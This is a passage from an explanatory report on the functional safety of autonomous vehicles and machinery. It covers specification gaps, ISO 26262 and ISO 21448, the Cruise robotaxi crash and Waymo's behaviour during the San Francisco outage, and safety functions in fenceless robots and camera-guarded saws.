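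Some systems that work without an operator do not face an open context. McDermid and colleagues mention the Docklands Light Railway in London, which has run autonomously for some time. Physical barriers control who can get onto the tracks, and a signalling system controls the trains. According to McDermid and colleagues, such systems have good safety records. In those surroundings, engineers can list most of what might happen and prevent much of the rest. The owner of an open yard could fence off a lane for the robot for the same reason, but the robot would no longer need to steer around people.

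### The semantic gap

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify the semantic gap. For the emergency stop, the gap is small. The designer wants the robot to stop if something is too close, and the specification adds little more than a distance. The gap is larger for the evasive manoeuvre, where the designer wants the robot to get past people without endangering or obstructing anyone. To specify this, somebody has to define what counts as endangering a person, how much room a person needs, and what the robot should do if it cannot give everyone enough room.

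They trace the gap to three causes, all of which apply to the yard. The first is that the surroundings are complex and unpredictable. The second is that the system itself is too, since the robot combines several sensors with software that interprets their data, and its model of the yard is incomplete. The third is that people hand the system decisions that used to require human interpretation or ethical judgement. A forklift driver who used to carry the parts might guess that a man kneeling beside a pallet is about to stand up, or that a waving colleague wants the driver to stop. The driver's instructions did not have to mention either case, but for the robot, somebody has to specify both or find another way to produce the right behaviour.

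Burton and colleagues acknowledge that engineers of any complex system have to check whether the specification matches what people want, and that they have established methods for this, such as requirements reviews and field tests. They argue that this check becomes much harder when the environment is unpredictable and the system makes more of the decisions. *Safe AI* (2022) adds that the gap between the specification and what people want weakens the later assessment. If engineers cannot fully specify what the robot should do, they will have trouble defining when it is safe enough, and others will have less reason to trust a safety case based on that definition.

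Poddey and colleagues use "semantic gap" more narrowly, for what goes missing when people put an idea into words. They call the difference between the effect of a specification and the behaviour people actually need a "specification gap". Such gaps persist, they explain, because each stage of development builds only on the result of the previous one. If the first description of the yard leaves out bicyclists, refining that description in later stages won't add them. Engineers have to return to the stage where they left the bicyclists out.

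The manufacturer could close known gaps by adding a special rule for each, such as one for bicyclists and later another for people pushing bicycles. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), developers of automated cars usually close the gaps they have identified by adding functions or operating modes. This makes the cars more complex and less flexible in dealing with the many rare cases that remain. The paper concludes that the practice does not address the semantic gap in general.

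### What an integrity level leaves out

An integrity level gives little indication of how often a safety function will meet a situation it was not designed for. The following calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose that the robot's evasive manoeuvre fails dangerously on 1 demand in 1,000 because of faults. Suppose also that 1 demand in 100 falls outside the context assumptions, for instance because a bicyclist is involved, and that half of the robot's responses in those cases are harmful:

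- harmful responses through faults: 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000
- harmful responses through context: 1/100 × 1/2 = 5 in 1,000

The combined rate is about 6 harmful responses in 1,000 demands instead of 1, but the integrity level stays the same because its target probabilities cover only random hardware faults.

The table shows what happens if the numbers change. In every row that includes demands outside the assumptions, half of the responses to those demands are harmful.

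| Failures through faults | Demands outside the context assumptions | Harmful responses per 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 5.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.05 |

In the third row, the manufacturer has made the hardware ten times as reliable, moving its failure rate from the SIL 2 band to the SIL 3 band. The rate of harmful responses falls by only 15% and is still five times the upper limit of the SIL 3 band. In the last row, unexpected situations are rare and hardly matter, as might be the case for the same robot in a closed hall with trained staff. The integrity level would be a reasonable guide to the robot's safety there, but a poor one in the yard.

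IEC 61508 would count the omission of bicyclists as a systematic fault, but that does not establish what share of demands will fall outside the assumptions. Nobody knows whether that share is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 before the robot has worked in a particular yard, and it may differ from one customer to the next.

*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) distinguishes functional safety from nominal safety, which concerns whether an autonomous vehicle's decisions are safe when nothing has malfunctioned. The automotive industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

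### Would hand-written software avoid the problem?

These difficulties with context would remain even if programmers wrote every line of the robot's software by hand instead of using machine learning, in which developers train software on examples. Adler and Klaes define an autonomous system partly by its use of software that is hard to interpret, but they treat the standards' lack of rules for AI as a separate problem.

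Under a simple rule for the evasive manoeuvre, the robot assumes that a person within 5 m will continue in a straight line at their current speed. It passes on the side with more room, and stops if neither side leaves at least 1 m. An auditor could read this rule in a few seconds and work out what the robot would do in any situation. The rule still fails if the person sees the robot and steps aside in the same direction, as people do when they meet in a corridor. It also fails if somebody is hidden behind the lorry on the side with more room.

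A mathematical proof does not remove such assumptions. Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program for constructing and checking proofs, to verify a broad class of obstacle avoidance methods for ground robots. Their models allow for reaction delays, inaccurate sensors and imperfect brakes. They proved several kinds of safety, and most of them require some knowledge or restriction concerning the surroundings:

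- **Static safety:** the robot never hits a stationary obstacle.
- **Passive safety:** the robot never hits anything while it is moving, provided that its designers know the top speed of moving obstacles.
- **Passive friendly safety:** the robot also leaves others enough room to avoid a collision, which requires a minimum for their braking power and a maximum for their reaction time.
- **Passive orientation safety:** the robot is responsible only for what its sensors cover, such as the front and sides, and others are responsible if they hit it from behind.

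If the yard robot's designers assume that obstacles move no faster than walking pace, the proof of passive safety does not cover the bicyclist. Mitsch and colleagues say that formal verification can find or rule out errors in a model but cannot show whether the model is realistic. Unlike a test, verification covers every case within the model, and its assumptions are written down where others can question them.

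Even the people who write a rule can overlook an assumption in it. In the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, the original formula for following another car compares how far each car travels before it comes to rest. Koopman and colleagues noticed that this works only if the cars are closest to each other at the end. Suppose that two cars drive at 20 m/s, that the car in front can brake at 5 m/s², and that the car behind brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of half a second. The car behind needs 10 m for the delay and 25 m for braking, while the car in front needs 40 m:

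10 + 25 − 40 = −5 m

The formula turns a negative result into zero, so it would permit the cars to drive with no gap. But the car in front slows down first, and the gap shrinks by about 1.7 m before the two cars reach the same speed. A car following 1 m behind would crash, even though the formula allows that distance. The formula involves no machine learning, and Intel was already using the rules in its test fleet. Koopman and colleagues were able to propose an extended formula for such cases because the original was a few lines of algebra that anyone could examine.

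Machine learning takes away much of that advantage. In an example from Burton and colleagues, a system assigns an 83% probability to a pedestrian being at a certain spot in a video image. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it assigns the same object a 26% probability of being a human and a 67% probability of being a road sign. People also find it hard to work out how the system reached either result. Developers may turn to machine learning because they cannot write down everything that makes a pedestrian recognisable. Burton and colleagues argue that this moves the difficulty elsewhere, since the developers must then show that the learned behaviour is what they intended. Learned models also make mistakes far more often than the stricter integrity levels would allow.

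McDermid and colleagues rank the two problems in the same order. They consider the most fundamental challenge to be that a machine makes decisions without the understanding of the world that people acquire as they grow up. They call machine learning a secondary, though very important, challenge. They propose, among other analyses, one for finding decisions that would be undesirable even if the machine had perfect information about its surroundings, so it applies to both hand-written and learned software.

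A safety function can use machine learning even if its response doesn't depend on the situation. For example, a press could use a camera and a trained model to detect a hand, and always respond by cutting the power. In a robot that has to steer around people, machine learning and situation-dependent responses usually come together, because the robot needs a way to tell a bicyclist from a pedestrian, and learned classifiers are one of the most powerful ways to do that.

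## Where has the assumption failed in road vehicles?

In an ordinary car, the driver decides when to brake, which way to swerve and whether it is safe to stop, and the car only has to carry out the commands reliably. The car's protective functions could stay fairly simple as long as a driver made these decisions. Carmakers have since moved more of the decisions into software, first in driver assistance and then in robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver.

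### How ISO 26262 counts on the driver

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, meaning they fail or do something their designers did not intend. It calls functions such as steering, which were not introduced for safety, "safety-related functions". Adler and Klaes describe a safety-related function as one that could contribute to violating a safety goal, such as that a car must not swerve on its own. They add that these functions are typically more complex than the protective functions in the second step of ISO 12100.

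The standard therefore covers complicated functions, but in an ordinary car the driver still decides where to steer. Adler and Klaes consider the standard's requirements insufficient for functions that need a high awareness of the situation.

The driver also affects how strict the requirements are, because controllability is one of the three factors that determine an ASIL. Engineers estimate how many people could still prevent the harm after the malfunction. These people are usually drivers, but a pedestrian who jumps aside can count too. The last column of the table shows the resulting ASIL for a malfunction that could kill someone in a common driving situation.

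| Class | Meaning | People able to avoid the harm | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone | No ASIL |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | ASIL B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | ASIL C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | ASIL D |

If a car's brakes lose their power assistance, the driver can still stop the car by pressing the pedal much harder. If engineers judge that 99% of drivers would manage this in time, the malfunction falls into class C1 and requires ASIL B. A driverless car has nobody to press the pedal, so unless the automation can produce the extra force, the same malfunction in the same brakes belongs in C3 and requires ASIL D.

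In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) collected lessons from convincing and faulty safety arguments they had observed, mainly for autonomous road vehicles. An excerpt from the paper, Safe Autonomy's *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), warns about fitting an automation kit to a car whose makers assumed a human driver when they applied ISO 26262. The kit then has to do everything the makers expected of that driver. It may have to brake harder, keep control after a tyre bursts, pump the brakes on a slippery road when the anti-lock system times out, or stop the car at night after the headlights fail.

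These expectations are context assumptions, and the kit's builders may have no practical way to find them all because they are in the carmaker's own analysis. The Safe Autonomy excerpt recommends that the builders analyse the vehicle's possible malfunctions themselves. It also recommends assuming that any defect already found in comparable production cars, such as a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the actual direction of travel, can happen.

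Specialists had noticed the wider problem by then. In *Product Integrity Assurance Argument Framework for Vehicle Autonomy*, Ward, Birch and Cousen (2017) listed several needs of autonomous vehicles that were outside the scope of the then-current edition of ISO 26262. One was fail-operational functionality, where a system keeps working after a fault because shutting it down would be dangerous. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) described the standard's suitability for highly automated vehicles as controversial.

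### Braking can be dangerous when nothing is broken

Automatic emergency braking looks like a simple safety function. If a radar or camera detects an obstacle and the driver does not react, the car brakes. The response is always the same, as with the light curtain on a press.

A car can't brake for everything ahead of it the way a press can stop for anything that interrupts its light curtain. Something is nearly always ahead of the car, such as a bridge, a parked van or a sign on the outside of a bend, so the software has to judge whether the car will hit the object and whether the driver is about to react.

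It may brake when nothing is in the way. Suppose that two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, one second apart, when the car in front brakes hard for a bridge that its software has taken for an obstacle. The driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard:

- gap between the cars: 25 m/s × 1 s = 25 m
- distance the second car covers before braking: 25 m/s × 1.5 s = 37.5 m

Automatic braking software may brake when it shouldn't, causing the car behind to run into the braking car. It may also fail to brake when it should, for example because a pedestrian in dark clothes is hard to see against the background at night. In both cases, every component can be working, and the program may do exactly what its developers specified.

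Developers can make the software wait for stronger evidence before it brakes. This reduces unnecessary braking, but the car then brakes too late, or not at all, for some real obstacles. The software also has to be very accurate because real emergencies are so rare. Suppose that a car passes a million harmless objects for every obstacle that it would otherwise hit. If the software misjudges only one harmless object in 100,000, the car still brakes ten times for nothing for each time it prevents a crash. (These numbers are invented.)

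A Ford recall shows that a manufacturing fault can cause a similar hazard. According to Justia's *FORD ESCAPE 2023*, some cars left the factory with a misaligned radar module. Their adaptive cruise control could mistake an overhead object for one in the car's path and slow or stop the car, and automatic emergency braking could work less well or not at all. Dealers fixed this by adjusting the radar's angle. If a correctly aligned radar makes the same mistake because it cannot measure height well at a distance, the car behind is in just as much danger, but the dealer has no misalignment to correct.

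### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

The automotive industry responded to this problem with ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), including hazards from foreseeable misuse. The standard's term for the underlying weakness is "functional insufficiency". The specification may be inadequate, for instance because it omits cyclists, or the system may not perform well enough, as with the radar that cannot measure height. Such a weakness can go unnoticed for years until a triggering condition exposes it, such as a metal bridge just behind the crest of a hill. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on the rest of the scene, including how closely the next car is following.

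Developers look for such combinations and change the design where they can. They might add a camera that recognises bridges or limit how hard the car brakes on radar evidence alone. They must also decide how much risk may remain, which the standard calls an acceptance criterion, and how much testing it takes to show that the system meets it. Suppose that a manufacturer accepts one unnecessary emergency braking in 100,000 hours of driving. If such events occur at random, even a system that only just misses this target has a fair chance of getting through a short test without one. To reduce that chance to 5%, the test must last

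100,000 hours × ln(20) ≈ 300,000 hours

without a single unnecessary braking. At an average of 50 km/h, that is 15 million km. The result also depends on the test routes having about as many bridges behind crests as the roads on which customers drive.

ISO 21448 addresses this by distinguishing hazardous scenarios that developers know about from those they have yet to discover. Developers can test the known scenarios individually. They have to search for the others, for example with long drives on varied roads or simulations that combine conditions at random, and then argue that whatever they have missed is rare enough. ISO 21448 puts much more emphasis than ISO 26262 on what engineers have overlooked, but it does not specify when they have searched enough in an open context.

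The first version, ISO/PAS 21448, was a preliminary specification from 2019. Adler and Klaes note that its scope included driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 of the scale published by the engineering society SAE. At these levels the car may steer and control its speed, but a human driver has to watch the road and step in when needed. According to the specification, higher levels might need additional measures. If a manufacturer had relied on it for a robotaxi, the unwritten argument that meeting its requirements makes the car safe would have had gaps, which is the situation Adler and Klaes warned about.

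The full standard, published in 2022, covers levels 1 to 5, including cars that need no driver. This removes the limit on scope that Adler and Klaes pointed out. Developers of a robotaxi still face a harder search than developers of an emergency brake, because no driver is there to deal with whatever the search misses.

### Standards for cars without a driver

Three further documents deal with automated driving more directly:

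| Document | First published | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | 2020 | The safety case for an autonomous product |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI in safety-related functions of road vehicles |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Designing and testing a whole automated driving system, mainly at levels 3 and 4 |

UL 4600 is an American standard that focuses on levels 4 and 5, according to IVDS's *Project Archives*. At level 4, a car drives itself under certain conditions without needing a human to take over. UL 4600 calls for a safety case from the manufacturer and, as Adler and Klaes describe, for safety performance indicators, which are used to check the safety case's claims after deployment. ISO/PAS 8800 helps developers produce evidence about machine learning for a safety case. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on combining functional safety, SOTIF and other concerns for the vehicle as a whole. It also covers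 level 3, where the car drives itself but may prompt a human to take over.

The United Nations has moved in the same direction. Its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, whose rules many countries use to approve vehicles, adopted guidelines for automated driving systems in June 2024 and aimed to complete a binding regulation by mid-2026. Under the guidelines, a manufacturer presents a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence. Authorities also audit how the manufacturer manages safety, and the manufacturer reports on its vehicles once they are on the road. In the United States, where the best-documented failures have occurred, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead.

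### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines into one.

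The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light changed, a pedestrian started to cross against her signal on the far side of the junction. The times in the table are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing. The robotaxi is travelling at 9 km/h. Its software predicts that she will cross its lane, and it keeps accelerating. |
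| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi has reached 22 km/h. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in front of the Nissan. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without having braked. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software stops tracking her reliably. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 m ahead. The robotaxi is travelling at 30 km/h. |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering. |
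| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 30 km/h. The software registers an impact on the side of the car. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car while it is still moving. |
| 5.8 | The software detects wheel slip, caused by the pedestrian's legs, and slows the car to a halt. |
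| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good. |

The car had dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman notes that the car might have dragged her up to 30 m if the slipping wheel had not triggered the second stop.

The second movement was part of the design. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that its cars were meant to reduce risk and disruption after a collision. In many cases they pulled over out of traffic, and in others they stayed where they were, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software took this collision for a side impact and chose to pull over.

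The software worked out the point of impact from what it had been tracking just before. But the pedestrian was so close to the car that its bodywork largely hid her from the lidar sensors. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout the event, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them as parts of a person. A map error also contributed. According to Cruise, the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane, so it tried to pull over to that lane.

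### Which assumption failed?

Koopman criticises the idea of a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle tries to reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. He points out that nothing guarantees the risk in this state is minimal, despite the name. The SAE document that defines the term describes it as a way "to reduce the risk of crash" and states that the document itself does not cover safety. Reaching the state can also be dangerous. Stopping at the kerb may be safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but driving there is dangerous if someone is trapped under the car.

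The rule for choosing a response was therefore a situation-specific safety function. Its critical context assumption was that the software could tell what the car had hit and where the person was now. This is difficult in the first fraction of a second after a collision, when sensors are partly blocked and people are no longer where they were.

Cruise put more emphasis on the Nissan. It described the first impact as unavoidable because the other car had thrown the pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan did start the chain of events, and its driver fled the scene. Koopman disagrees that the robotaxi could not have avoided her. Using Exponent's figures, he argues that it would have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. A rough calculation supports him. At 8.2 m/s, with 6.6 m to go, the car would have needed a deceleration of

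8.2² ÷ (2 × 6.6) ≈ 5 m/s²

With a delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes act, the figure rises to about 7 m/s², which a car with good brakes can achieve on a dry road with little to spare. Koopman adds that about two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the paths the software predicted for them were already consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for the possibility that other road users might collide with each other.

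None of this explains why the robotaxi started moving again, which Exponent attributed mainly to errors in perception. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent's report named three errors, about the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her and the car's own location. The recall supports this explanation, since Cruise changed the collision detection software and stated that a car with the update would have stayed still in the same situation.

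Koopman focuses more on the decision to move at all. The car set off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, although its software had recently tracked a nearby pedestrian and then lost her. Remote staff connected within five seconds and could see in the video that the car had hit someone. In his longer account, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he argues that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

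Both explanations fit the facts, but they suggest different remedies. Better collision detection helps if the next collision resembles this one. A rule to wait after any possible contact with a person would also help when the software misreads a collision in some new way, so the decision rule is the more important cause. The drawback of waiting is that a stopped car can block the street. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers wanted cars to move promptly because people had criticised the company for robotaxis that did this.

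It is harder to say whether ISO 26262 should have covered this hazard. The car did something its designers did not want in that situation, which on a broad reading is a malfunction. However, Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so Koopman uses the ISO 21448 term "functional insufficiencies". The classification affects how engineers would look for the problem. Checking the program against its specification would probably not reveal that a person lying against the car is hidden from the lidar, but searching for conditions that blind the sensors after a collision might.

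It would also have required somebody to take the scenario seriously. In internal discussions after the crash, Cruise staff called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. Koopman replies that developers' impressions of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. The exact sequence was unusual, and Cruise needed about three weeks to search its driving data and run simulations of comparable cases. But it is easy to foresee that somebody could end up under a car after a collision.

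The investigation is limited as evidence because Cruise paid for it and the technical part is heavily redacted, as Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) also pointed out. The investigators also excluded safety engineering practices from their scope, so the case does not establish whether an auditor following a standard would have missed the gap. However, it shows in detail how a protective response can harm someone when the software misreads the situation.

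Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. California had already suspended its permits, partly because the company had not told regulators clearly about the dragging. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three with injuries. In all five, the car took avoiding action but could not prevent the collision.

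### When stopping is the wrong response

The Cruise robotaxi would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had stayed stopped, but in other situations staying stopped causes the harm. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo robotaxis stopped and did not cross the junctions, while others stopped in the middle, forcing human drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

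The cars had a rule for this situation, which was to treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone has to stop and take turns. But according to Waymo's statement, quoted by Stanford CIS, a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars successfully passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog delayed the responses.

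An invented example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 40 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 80 a minute. At 70 requests a minute, hardly any cars wait long, but at 100 the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and the next car has to wait seven and a half minutes.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes most of the gridlock to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled traffic lights. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. They relied on the context assumption that only a few cars would need help at a time. That assumption failed once the fleet had grown and an outage was widespread, even though the rule had not changed.

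An analysis of one car at a time could easily miss this hazard, because a power cut affects many cars at once. An engineer might reasonably accept the risk of one car waiting a few minutes at a junction, since that is a nuisance. In this outage, however, Stanford CIS observed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking one another. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, and warned that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could get in the way after an earthquake or a flood.

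Waymo's remedy makes the cars' response depend even more on the situation. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company was updating its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. If this lets a car cross more junctions without sending a request, there should be fewer requests. The update also adds a context assumption that the information about the power cut is correct.

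Stopped robotaxis have also delayed emergency crews. After a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car stopped across the road and temporarily blocked responders from reaching the scene. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) reports that a police officer then moved it. Standing still may have seemed safe when judged only by the car's own collision risk, but it endangered people further down the road who were waiting for an ambulance.

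By the summer of 2026, the federal regulator, NHTSA, was treating such incidents as a pattern. In a letter to developers, which Holland & Knight (2026) date to 8 July, it described driverless cars that had blocked ambulances and firefighters, driven into active emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares and traffic cones. NHTSA called the inability to deal with such scenes a "functional insufficiency", the term from ISO 21448, and rejected the view that they are rare edge cases. A developer can hardly leave such scenes out of its hazard analysis after the regulator has told it to expect them.

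Individual incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency crews show that standstill is not always a safe state on public roads. They are not enough to determine how often robotaxis cause such obstructions, or whether human drivers do so more often per kilometre. After such incidents, Texas introduced rules that require operators to have licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

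Operators also rely on remote staff when a car cannot determine what to do. US senator Markey (2026) found that companies differ widely in their policies and in the qualifications they require of these staff, and he asked the regulator to investigate.

Self-driving cars have also failed to stop when they should have, so a rule that makes them stop less readily would not solve the problem. Transport Topics (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after some had driven through construction zones at speed, and that its cars had repeatedly failed to slow down or stop for school buses. On the same trip, a car may have to wait for a school bus and clear the way for an ambulance.

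## Where does the assumption fail in machinery?

Machine builders traditionally protected people by keeping them away from moving parts. A fence or a light curtain marked the boundary, and the machine stopped when somebody crossed it. Manufacturers now want machines to work among people without a fence. The safety functions of some of these machines have to evaluate far more than those of others.

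| Machine | What the safety function has to judge | Main standard | Assumption under strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm that slows as a person approaches | How far away the nearest object is | ISO 10218 | The sensors cover every part of the body that could come close |
| Driverless truck or mobile robot | Whether anything is in the zone ahead, and which zone to use | ISO 3691-4 for industrial trucks | The site is a workplace with known traffic |
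| Circular saw with a camera | Whether the object near the blade is a hand or a piece of wood | ISO 13849 for the control system | Engineers can specify what the function has to recognise |
| Walking robot | How to stop without falling over | None yet; ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 | Cutting the power makes the machine safe |

### A robot arm that slows down for people

ISO revised ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in 2025. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways this standard and a related specification, ISO/TS 15066, let people and robots work together. The robot can stop while a person is in the shared space, or a person can guide the arm by hand. The robot can also limit its force so that a collision does not injure anyone, or adjust its speed according to how close people are.

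Engineers call adjusting the speed "speed and separation monitoring". Suppose an arm moves at 2 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to respond and brakes at 5 m/s². It stops after 0.5 seconds. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m and the arm covers 0.6 m, so the arm must start to stop when the person is still 1.4 m away. If the arm has already slowed to 0.5 m/s, it stops after 0.2 seconds, and 0.4 m is enough.

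The arm's response varies with the situation but, as under ISO 13855, it depends on a distance and a few fixed values, not on a prediction of where the person is going.

The assumptions mostly concern the sensors and what the arm is carrying. If the gripper holds a metal tube one metre long, the danger begins a metre closer to the person than the controller may account for. In an article for The Robot Report, the sensor developer Veo describes a system that lets a robot keep working while a person's legs are a few metres away, until the person extends an arm towards it. This avoids many unnecessary stops, but the sensors must detect a single arm, even one reaching out from behind a pallet.

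Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that interrupting a physical action midway can also create new risks. For example, a robot arm might stop while holding a hot casting over a walkway.

### What a certified fenceless arm measures

Certifiers have already approved safety functions that respond to where people are. In February 2026, Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1 was the first fenceless, high-speed industrial arm certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849. SGS Fimko, the Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS, issued the certificate. According to Mantis, the arm has 47 safety functions, all at performance level d, the second highest of five.

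The company's announcement describes "range-based object detection", which monitors moving objects near the arm so that the arm can adjust its speed and behaviour, but does not specify the type of sensor. The Robot Report, relaying the company's description of a related two-armed robot, calls the underlying system a reflex that reacts when a person enters the robot's path. The trade article *Fenceless MR-1 Robot Sets New Benchmark for Human-Robot Safety* also credits the MR-1 with predictive AI, but it is unclear whether any certified safety function depends on prediction.

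If the safety functions work from distance, as the company's description suggests, they require little interpretation. The arm can slow down for a trolley just as it does for a person. It does not have to recognise a face, infer anyone's intentions or choose a side on which to pass. But it must measure distance quickly. At its stated top speed of 10 m/s, the tip would cover the arm's 0.9 m reach in 0.09 seconds, so the arm can only move that fast when nobody is near.

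The certificate also covers only the robot itself, because it refers to the first part of ISO 10218. The second part deals with integrating the robot into an application. Whoever installs the arm still has to consider what it carries and what might hide a person from its sensors.

Other certified products work similarly. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* describes a system that measures distance with light and slows a robot as a person approaches. It stops the robot if "someone or something" gets too close, so it does not need to distinguish people from objects. Control Design's *Acoustic and capacitive 3D sensors make their presence felt at Automate* describes a certified sensor for mobile robots that uses sound to detect people and obstacles at all heights. That article relies on the manufacturer's claims.

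These products are good evidence that existing standards allow more than a fixed response. Even the cobot in Adler and Klaes's example, which slows down only when somebody is close, fits the rules for speed and separation monitoring. But in each case, the right response follows from something that engineers can measure. None of the certificates shows that an assessor would accept a safety function that has to understand what people are doing.

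### Driverless trucks and mobile robots

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks. A simple truck brakes whenever its scanner detects something in a fixed zone ahead. However, a zone wide enough for an open hall will also make the truck stop for the racks in a narrow aisle. The designer can have the truck switch to a narrower zone in the aisle, but then it has to determine its location correctly. If it uses the narrow zone in the open hall by mistake, it may detect a person approaching from the side too late, even though the scanner and brakes are working.

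ISO is also preparing a separate standard for industrial mobile robots, which ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* lists as a working draft. The draft applies to workplaces where public access is barred or restricted. It does not cover industrial trucks, which fall under ISO 3691-4, or agricultural, forestry, earth-moving or mining machinery.

This scope means engineers don't have to design for children or passers-by, but they must assume that access is controlled where the machine operates. An open work yard may fall within the scope if the company restricts access, but visiting lorry drivers and employees on bicycles will still be there.

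The manufacturer cannot keep such an assumption true after delivery, so part of the responsibility falls on the company using the robot. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that in the United States, the industry association A3 published a standard on the user's duties in daily operation. These duties can help if the user knows which conditions matter, but a warehouse manager who allows bicycles into the yard may not know that the robot's designers assumed there would be none.

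### A saw that has to recognise a hand

A circular saw cannot stop for everything that comes near its blade, because the operator has to push wood into it. An ordinary light curtain would interrupt every cut. A camera with trained software could recognise a hand and stop the blade only then. The safety response is always to stop the blade, and the difficulty is in deciding when.

*The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) lists safety-zone monitoring in circular saws among the possible safety-critical uses of AI in industry. According to the paper, some of the listed applications already exist as assistance functions, such as a hand guard from the saw maker Altendorf. An assistance function can prevent injuries, but the manufacturer does not rely on it when claiming that the machine is safe, so the saw still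 needs its conventional protection. Wolny and colleagues expect that such applications could one day qualify as safety functions and make production more flexible.

The software's errors would then matter much more. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of trained models in common classification tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even when developers have applied many of the usual measures. Suppose that a hand comes dangerously close to the blade once in a 40-hour week, and that the software misses one such hand in 1,000:

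1/1,000 per week ÷ 40 hours per week = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is 2.5 times the upper limit of the SIL 1 band. It amounts to one missed hand in about 20 years on a single saw, or one a week across 1,000 saws. The comparison with SIL 1 only gives a sense of scale, because the probabilities for each SIL apply to random hardware faults. A camera also takes several pictures as the hand approaches, so the software has more than one chance to recognise it, but a glove that makes the software miss the hand in one picture will probably do so in the next.

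ISO 13849 can help the manufacturer make the camera's electronics and the blade's brake reliable, but it helps much less with specifying what the software should recognize as a hand. A hand at a saw may be gloved, covered in sawdust, missing a finger or half hidden under a board. Developers therefore train the software on example pictures and assume that the hands in the workshop will look similar enough.

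Camera systems that stop a saw when they detect a finger also have to avoid false alarms. If the software mistakes a knot in the wood for a finger, the saw stops in the middle of a cut. An operator who loses several workpieces this way may switch the camera off.

### A robot that falls when its power is cut

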